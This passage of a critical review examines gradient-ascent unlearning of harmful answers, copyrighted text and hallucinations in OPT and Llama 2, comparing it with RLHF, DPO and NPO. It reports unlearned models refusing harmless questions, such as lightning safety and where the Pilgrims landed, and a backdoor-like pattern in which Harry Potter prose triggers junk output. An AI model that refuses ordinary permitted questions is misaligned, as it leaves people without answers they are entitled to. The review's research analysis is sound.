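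Normal answers broke down easily in the same runs. After 1,000 batches of ascent alone, OPT-1.3B responded to a question about which language all Europeans speak by printing "### Answer:" over and over. The model did not tolerate ascent by itself, although Yao and colleagues had defended the method partly on the grounds that language models are large enough to withstand such a crude operation. Ordinary training on the normal answers didn't preserve performance well either. The KL term worked best, probably because it specifies a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, while an ordinary training example identifies only the correct one.

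The normal set must also have the same format as the forget set. If all the harmful examples are questions and all the normal ones are passages from novels, the model can learn to write nonsense whenever it sees a question. It would then appear to have unlearned harmful behavior, although it had only learned to recognize a format. The whole note in Minsky's Bach story, which Yao had retold in his dissertation, is the same kind of shortcut. The authors therefore paired harmful questions with TruthfulQA questions, and passages from Harry Potter with passages from other books.

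### Three tests on Llama 2

Yao and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 (7B). They used the plain version of Llama 2 because Meta had already aligned the chat version. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on BookCorpus without unlearning. GA and GA+Mismatch ran for 1,000 batches, with two examples per batch for Llama 2.

The table gives the Llama 2 results on prompts that were not in the forget set. Diversity is the share of unique tokens in those outputs. The quality rows give a separate reward model's scores for answers to normal prompts, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

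| Test | Original | Fine-tuned on books | GA | GA+Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | 51.5% | 52.5% | 1% | 3% |
| – diversity | 0.358 | 0.397 | 0.955 | 0.167 |
| – normal quality | −3.338 | −2.936 | −4.252 | −3.438 |
| Harry Potter leak rate | 81% | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| – diversity | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| – normal quality | −4.657 | −4.637 | −4.664 | −4.827 |
| Hallucination rate | 45.5% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
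| – diversity | 0.473 | 0.475 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| – normal quality | −3.467 | −3.144 | −2.579 | −2.100 |

**Harmful answers.** The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and a moderation model trained on the same dataset judged 200 answers to new prompts. The share flagged as harmful fell from 51.5% to 1% or 3%, depending on the method, a drop far too large to be chance. The difference between GA and GA+Mismatch could be chance, since it is only two flagged answers against six. Yao and colleagues ran no statistical tests, which they considered too costly.

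Yao and colleagues describe the unlearned models' normal answers as close to the original's, which somewhat overstates the results for Llama 2. Under GA, quality fell noticeably. GA+Mismatch kept the quality score almost level, but a separate measure of similarity to the original model's answers fell from −0.421 to −1.319, the lowest of the four versions. In a preprint, they credited mismatch with protecting normal answers, a claim the NeurIPS version omits. Compared with plain GA, mismatch improved quality on all three models in this test, but in only one of the six comparisons in the other two tests.

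To test unlearning on copyrighted text, Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to ensure it was in their training data. They then unlearned part of the book and tested on the rest. They prompted the models with passages of about 200 characters and used BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, to compare the next 200 characters of output with the book. The leak rate fell from 81% to 0% or 1%, even for passages outside the unlearned part, and the models could still continue other books about as well as before.

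A diversity of 0.007 corresponds to a single token repeated about 140 times. The model had learned to recognize Harry Potter and respond with junk. This resembles a backdoor in form, with the book's prose as the trigger, and the test can't show whether the text is gone from the weights or only blocked.

The 81% is also less alarming than it sounds, because the measure seems to count text that resembles Harry Potter, not just copied text. The threshold for a leak was only a tenth of an average BLEU score computed from the book's sentences. In one printed example, the prompt stops as Dudley bawls that he doesn't "want h". In the book he doesn't want Harry in his room, but the original Llama 2 has him refuse hamburgers and demand pork chops. The model also invented the text in its other printed examples.

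For the hallucination test, the forget set consisted of wrong answers from HaluEval, a collection of misleading questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was at least 10% more similar to the recorded wrong answer than to the correct one. Yao and colleagues explain that the model only has to learn which kind of question to leave unanswered, which it can do because HaluEval's questions differ in style from TruthfulQA's. They agree that it's otherwise hard to see how unlearning a wrong answer about one singer could prevent a wrong answer about another. This is close to the shortcut they had warned about, except that the model uses the question's style instead of its format. The model they measured stops answering HaluEval-like questions, including those it would have got right.

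"Large Language Model Unlearning" treats the remaining 8.5% of outputs classed as hallucinations as a sign that hallucination is harder to unlearn than harmfulness. Judging by the diversity scores, most of these outputs were probably junk that the similarity measure happened to place nearer the wrong answer. If they had all been ordinary wrong answers, they alone would have raised average diversity to about 0.04, several times what the paper reports.

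### Blanks, refusals and harmless questions

Most of the sample outputs in the paper's appendix look much better than this, with GA and GA+Mismatch repeatedly answering harmful prompts with "I can't assist it." But Yao and coauthors first ran these outputs through a nonsense detector and replaced whatever it caught with that sentence. A developer could do the same in a real product with almost no overhead. However, because of the replacements, the samples can't show what Llama 2 wrote under GA in the harmfulness test, where its diversity was a puzzling 0.955.

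The samples also include refusals of harmless questions. Both unlearned versions of Llama 2 refused to say how to reduce the risk of being struck by lightning, which was one of the supposedly harmful test prompts. After the hallucination test, both refused to say where the Pilgrims first landed, a normal question the method was supposed to leave alone. OPT-2.7B refused a question about countries that drink less coffee than Mexico. The paper gives no refusal rate for harmless questions, though its conclusion acknowledges that the method might cause such refusals.

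Yao and colleagues also tried training the refusal into the model. On OPT-1.3B, they replaced the random answers in the mismatch loss with "I can't assist it." and readjusted the weights of the three losses. The harmful rate on new prompts was 3%, the same as for GA, while diversity rose from 0.101 to 0.816. Normal answers were better than under GA but worse than under GA+Mismatch. This result weakens the original argument for accepting nonsense, which was that helpful answers to thousands of harmful questions are expensive to write. A refusal is also a positive example, and the same sentence was enough for every question.

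## Unlearning as a cheap alternative to RLHF, and how the case held up, 2023–2026

Yao and colleagues gave four reasons for a developer with little money and computing power to choose unlearning over RLHF. First, bad examples are cheaper to collect than the good answers RLHF needs. Second, unlearning takes far less computation. Third, a developer who knows which data caused a bad behavior does better to remove that data's effect directly than to outweigh it with good examples. Fourth, stopping harmful answers matters more than giving helpful ones.

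The claim that bad examples are cheaper to collect than good ones is mostly right, since user reports and automated red teaming can supply them. But someone still has to decide which outputs are bad. The experiments didn't measure the cost of that labeling, because the harmful answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset other researchers had already labeled.

The claim about computation is the strongest. A step of unlearning takes about as much computation as a step of fine-tuning, and a typical run had only 1,000 batches. The estimate omits the search for settings. In the harmfulness tests alone, the weight on gradient ascent ranged from 0.05 to 2 and the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0002, depending on the model and the variant. Each trial also requires reading outputs, since the loss doesn't show how well the unlearning worked. Still, if one run takes 2% of the time of RLHF, a developer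 can do 50 runs in the same computing time, and RLHF needs tuning too.

The claim about direct removal is much weaker, and no experiment in the paper tests it. In the harmfulness test, Yao and his coauthors didn't know which training data had caused the behavior. In the Harry Potter test they did know, but they didn't run RLHF for comparison.

RLHF is also less indirect than they suggest. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning updates the weights after an answer y to a prompt x by

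θ ← θ + η R ∇log P(y | x; θ)

where R is the reward. If R is −1, this is exactly a step of gradient ascent on the loss of y. The practical difference is where the answers come from. In reinforcement learning the model writes them during training, so an answer that it no longer gives drops out of the process. In unlearning they come from a fixed file, and ascent keeps pushing down answers that the model stopped giving long ago.

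Whether stopping harm should come first depends on the product. Harmful answers reduce users' trust, as Yao and colleagues argue, but so do blank replies and refusals of harmless questions. The moderation model that scored the answers could have produced blank replies even more cheaply by screening answers before anyone saw them, with no unlearning. A filter doesn't help a company that publishes its model's weights, though, because anyone who downloads them can leave the filter out.

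### The comparison on OPT-1.3B

Yao and colleagues ran the full RLHF pipeline on OPT-1.3B with PKU-SafeRLHF data and mostly default settings, using one Nvidia A100 GPU. Unlearning on the same GPU took about 2% of the time. The time axis of their chart ends at eight hours, so unlearning probably took less than ten minutes.

They then gave each model 200 prompts from the forget set and 200 new harmful prompts. The table converts their percentages into numbers of harmful answers. The diversity scores are for the unlearned prompts, and normal quality is scored as in the Llama 2 tests (less negative is better).

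| Model | Harmful answers, unlearned prompts | Harmful answers, new prompts | Diversity | Normal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 (47%) | 106 (53%) | 0.787 | −3.599 |
| SFT only | 68 (34%) | 76 (38%) | 0.801 | −2.916 |
| Full RLHF | 8 (4%) | 15 (7.5%) | 0.868 | −3.212 |
| GA | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) | 0.118 | −3.838 |
| GA+Mismatch | 12 (6%) | 14 (7%) | 0.832 | −2.982 |
| GA with stock refusal | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) | 0.864 | −3.257 |

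GA gave fewer harmful answers than RLHF, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the two methods were equally safe, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time on the unlearned prompts and about 7% of the time on the new ones. One question, about stealing from a casino cashier, also appears twice in the printed samples, so the 200 prompts may not all be different. GA+Mismatch and RLHF gave nearly the same number of harmful answers.

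GA got its low count because its outputs were mostly spaces and nonsense, which gave the moderation model nothing to flag. This is also why its diversity score was 0.118, against 0.868 for RLHF. The abstract's claim of "better alignment performance than RLHF" is too generous. GA+Mismatch produced real sentences, but it was trained to answer harmful questions with unrelated text, and an irrelevant sentence can get the same diversity score as a useful one.

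Yao and his coauthors reply that the comparison even favors RLHF, because the RLHF model had good examples to learn from. Their argument is fair if the only goal is to stop harm. But RLHF was also meant to teach the model to respond well to those prompts, and nobody measured whether it did.

The stock-refusal variant is a better reply because it kept GA's low harm counts, with diversity and normal quality almost level with RLHF. But the diversity score is misleading here too. It measures repetition within a single output, so a model that gives the same short refusal to every question scores high. The experiment also lacks an obvious control, a model trained on the refusal sentence without gradient ascent. If that worked equally well, the method would just be a small amount of supervised fine-tuning.

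All of this evidence comes from one small model. Another weakness is the use of a moderation model as the judge. Yao and colleagues trust it because it was trained on the same dataset that the forget set came from, but a judge with a different definition of harm might give different results.

The most important missing comparison is with direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still needs good answers, but it avoids most of the computation that makes RLHF slow, so unlearning would probably have saved far less computation compared with DPO than with RLHF. Yao and colleagues neither tested DPO nor cited it, even in the 2024 version.

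### Who was first

Yao and colleagues called their work "the first to explore LLM unlearning" in a 2023 workshop abstract, and "among the first" in the 2024 conference version. The conference version also contains the stronger claim that "there has not been any LLM unlearning benchmark data or method" before theirs.

That sentence is wrong, because a year earlier Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had used gradient ascent to make language models forget text they had memorized. Their largest model had 2.7 billion weights, the same size as the second largest in Yao's experiments. They also claimed to be first, but only at unlearning specific sequences of tokens in language models. The 54 references in the 2024 version of Yao's paper don't include their work.

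Jang and colleagues also had a rule for when to stop, which Yao's method lacks. They took passages of 200 tokens that were known to be fairly easy to extract and measured how much of each the model could still reproduce. A passage counted as forgotten once the model did no better on it than on text it had never seen. They reported little or no loss on general tests for the larger models, and in an extreme case the 1.3-billion-weight model's score on one word-prediction test rose from 57.4% to 67.5%. Forgetting many passages at once damaged the model considerably, but they reduced the damage by unlearning the passages in smaller groups.

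Jang and colleagues wanted only to stop a model from reciting particular passages, whereas Yao, Xu and Liu wanted it to stop a whole kind of behavior, including in reply to prompts outside the forget set. They also presented unlearning as a substitute for RLHF, which Jang and colleagues had not done. A claim to priority on those points would be much easier to defend. Later reviewers seem to agree. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes Jang's method first and then introduces Yao's as "another" approach based on gradient ascent.

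### "Rethinking Machine Unlearning"

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), which Yao co-wrote, credits both Jang's paper and Yao's with gradient ascent. Sijia Liu of Michigan State University is the first author, and Yao, listed second, contributed equally with Jinghan Jia.

They define the task as removing the influence of chosen "unlearning targets", and the abilities that go with them, while preserving performance on everything else. A target may be a set of training data, as in a copyright dispute, or an ability, which is the more practical choice for safety. The developer has to state which prompts the change should affect and which it should leave alone. They write that earlier work often left that boundary unclear.

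The scope of unlearning determines how to test the result. Questions much like those in the forget set are the easy cases. Liu and colleagues also recommend testing harder ones, such as paraphrases, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and translations, since unlearning in English may not carry over to other languages. The tests should also include hard questions just outside the scope. For example, a model that has unlearned economics should still be able to answer questions about econometrics. They also recommend tests against people who are actively trying to recover the forgotten material.

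The 2023 experiments fall well short of this. The new harmful prompts came from the same dataset as the forget set, and the normal ones were plain factual questions that did not sound harmful. A harder test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the refusal to explain how to avoid lightning suggests the unlearned models would have done badly on it.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning* also qualifies the 2023 paper in other ways:

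- RLHF, which the earlier paper had called resource-intense, is now "sometimes resource-intense". Unlearning can itself be expensive on models with hundreds of billions of weights.
- Gradient ascent alone is sensitive to its settings and can ruin a model.
- Knowing the cause of a behavior is harder than the argument for direct removal assumes. A model that recites Harry Potter may have learned it from the book or from online discussions, or it may be copying from search results.
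- For hallucinations, the suggested use shrinks to unlearning false material behind widely shared misconceptions.

Liu and colleagues cite Yao's paper for the task of removing toxic answers, but they produced their sample answer, "I cannot assist you with that topic," by training the model to prefer refusals.

They still see a case for changing the weights. They acknowledge that prompts and filters can match fine-tuning in unlearning tests, but argue that these may not produce a genuinely unlearned model and are easier to get around. This is a better argument than low cost for choosing unlearning over a filter, but it holds only if unlearning actually removes something from the model.

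### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a simple repair for gradient ascent's lack of a stopping point, usually called NPO. They started from DPO, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, and dropped the better answer. For a bad answer y to a prompt x, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

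L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant chosen by the developer. Reducing r reduces the loss, but never below zero. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the bad answer becomes unlikely, w shrinks toward zero. Suppose the answer has 50 tokens and training has cut the probability of each to 40% of its original value. Then r is about 10⁻²⁰. With β = 0.1, r^β is about 0.01 and w is about 0.02, so NPO's step is about a fiftieth the size of gradient ascent's. A smaller β delays the slowdown, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

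Zhang and colleagues proved the benefit for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. Under gradient ascent, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO they move in proportion to its logarithm. The weights still keep moving under NPO, but they slow down so much that the exact stopping time matters far less.

They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a model never trained on those authors. The forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test shows no significant difference between the two models' behavior on the forgotten questions (p > 0.05).

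Gradient ascent on Llama 2 chat was best at forgetting 1% of the authors at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse. Used alone, it soon drove the model's general usefulness to zero. For 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data passed the test while keeping the model useful. With adjusted weights, the same combination passed even for 90%.

One of the losing methods was close to Yao's GA, combining ascent with a KL term on normal data, although with the divergence taken in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ascent with random mismatch. TOFU also gives higher scores to models that resemble a retrained model, a goal Yao and his coauthors had rejected for harmful behavior. Zhang and colleagues concede that gibberish may be tolerable to someone who only wants to prevent undesirable output. Their results show that ascent is unstable, which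 is a problem for any use of it, but they don't show which method is better at stopping harmful answers.

Yao and colleagues cited NPO in the 2024 version of their paper but declined to compare their method with it or other follow-up work. They thought the comparison would be unfair because the later researchers had been able to study their paper in detail. That may be a reason not to judge the 2023 paper by later results, but a developer choosing a method still needs the comparison.

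Later evidence partly supports Yao's choice of target. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined the kind of model that TOFU treats as the ideal, one never trained on the forgotten authors. GPT-4o classed 74% of that model's answers about those authors as hallucinations, so an unlearned model that imitated it perfectly would hallucinate too.

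Yuan and colleagues also found damage that a common score for overlap with the correct answer does not detect. After gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, a model correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then kept repeating the word "work", and still got full marks. Instead of ascent, they train the model on the forget set to give all possible next tokens equal probability. The model still produces no useful answer, but unlike ascent, this training has a definite end point.

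### Damage, suppression and use in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods do less damage. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, describes ReGLU, a method that confines changes to parts of the network that matter little for the retained data. In one test, its developers combined it with gradient ascent on hazardous material and ordinary training on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity fell to 35.1%, where guessing would give 25%. The models kept at least 95% of their original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So a model can remain useful after training with the reversed loss that Yao used, if the changes are controlled much more carefully. However, multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of the quality of longer answers.

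The ranking of methods also depends on the metrics. Xu and colleagues discuss a comparison on TOFU in which gradient ascent plus ordinary training suppressed the target strongly but scored poorly on privacy, because the resulting model did not resemble a retrained one. Without the privacy score, the method ranked above a rival that had beaten it. The ranking without privacy is arguably the relevant one for a developer who, like Yao, wants to stop bad answers.

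It is much less clear that unlearning removes knowledge. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing its effects. They conclude that methods based on gradient ascent are meant to remove knowledge but often only suppress it, and that supposedly forgotten material can come back. No theory guarantees removal, and they found no direct experimental evidence of it.

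Some of the studies they review suggest that an unlearned model still recognizes the material it was supposed to forget. If it had forgotten a topic, it should treat questions about it like questions on anything else it had never learned. But inside the network, questions about the forgotten topic form their own cluster, far from both the retained questions and the ones the model has never seen. Putting a forgotten question next to an ordinary one can even make the model fail on the ordinary one. The forgotten material acts as a signal to stop answering, as the prose of Harry Potter seemed to do in Yao's test.

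In Yao's larger experiments, on Llama 2, the use of LoRA was a further obstacle to removal. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Ren and colleagues argue that a method that leaves the original weights frozen cannot truly erase what those weights contain.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Ren and colleagues point out that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough to keep a model from giving harmful answers. The evidence therefore undermines Yao's use of unlearning for copyrighted material more than his use of it for harmful behavior. Ren and colleagues also report that unlearning one kind of material, such as advice on theft, tends to suppress related material, such as bomb-making. Yao wanted this broader effect for harmful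 behavior, though it is a side effect when the target is a single fact.

RLHF and unlearning now look less like rivals. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) review more than 180 papers and describe the two as complementary. RLHF steers a model toward good answers, while unlearning, which they call "negative alignment", removes unwanted knowledge and abilities. This role is more modest than replacing RLHF, and it fits the evidence better, since none of these surveys reports a later result that repeats the 2% comparison on a large modern model.

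There is little public evidence on whether developers use unlearning in their products. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical service in which users ask for their data to be removed and the developer releases an updated model. They list scale and repeated requests among the problems that hold back wider use. Xu and colleagues add that changing the model isn't enough in newer systems, because an AI agent may keep the same information in its memory, stored documents or records of earlier tasks, and can retrieve it after the model has unlearned it.
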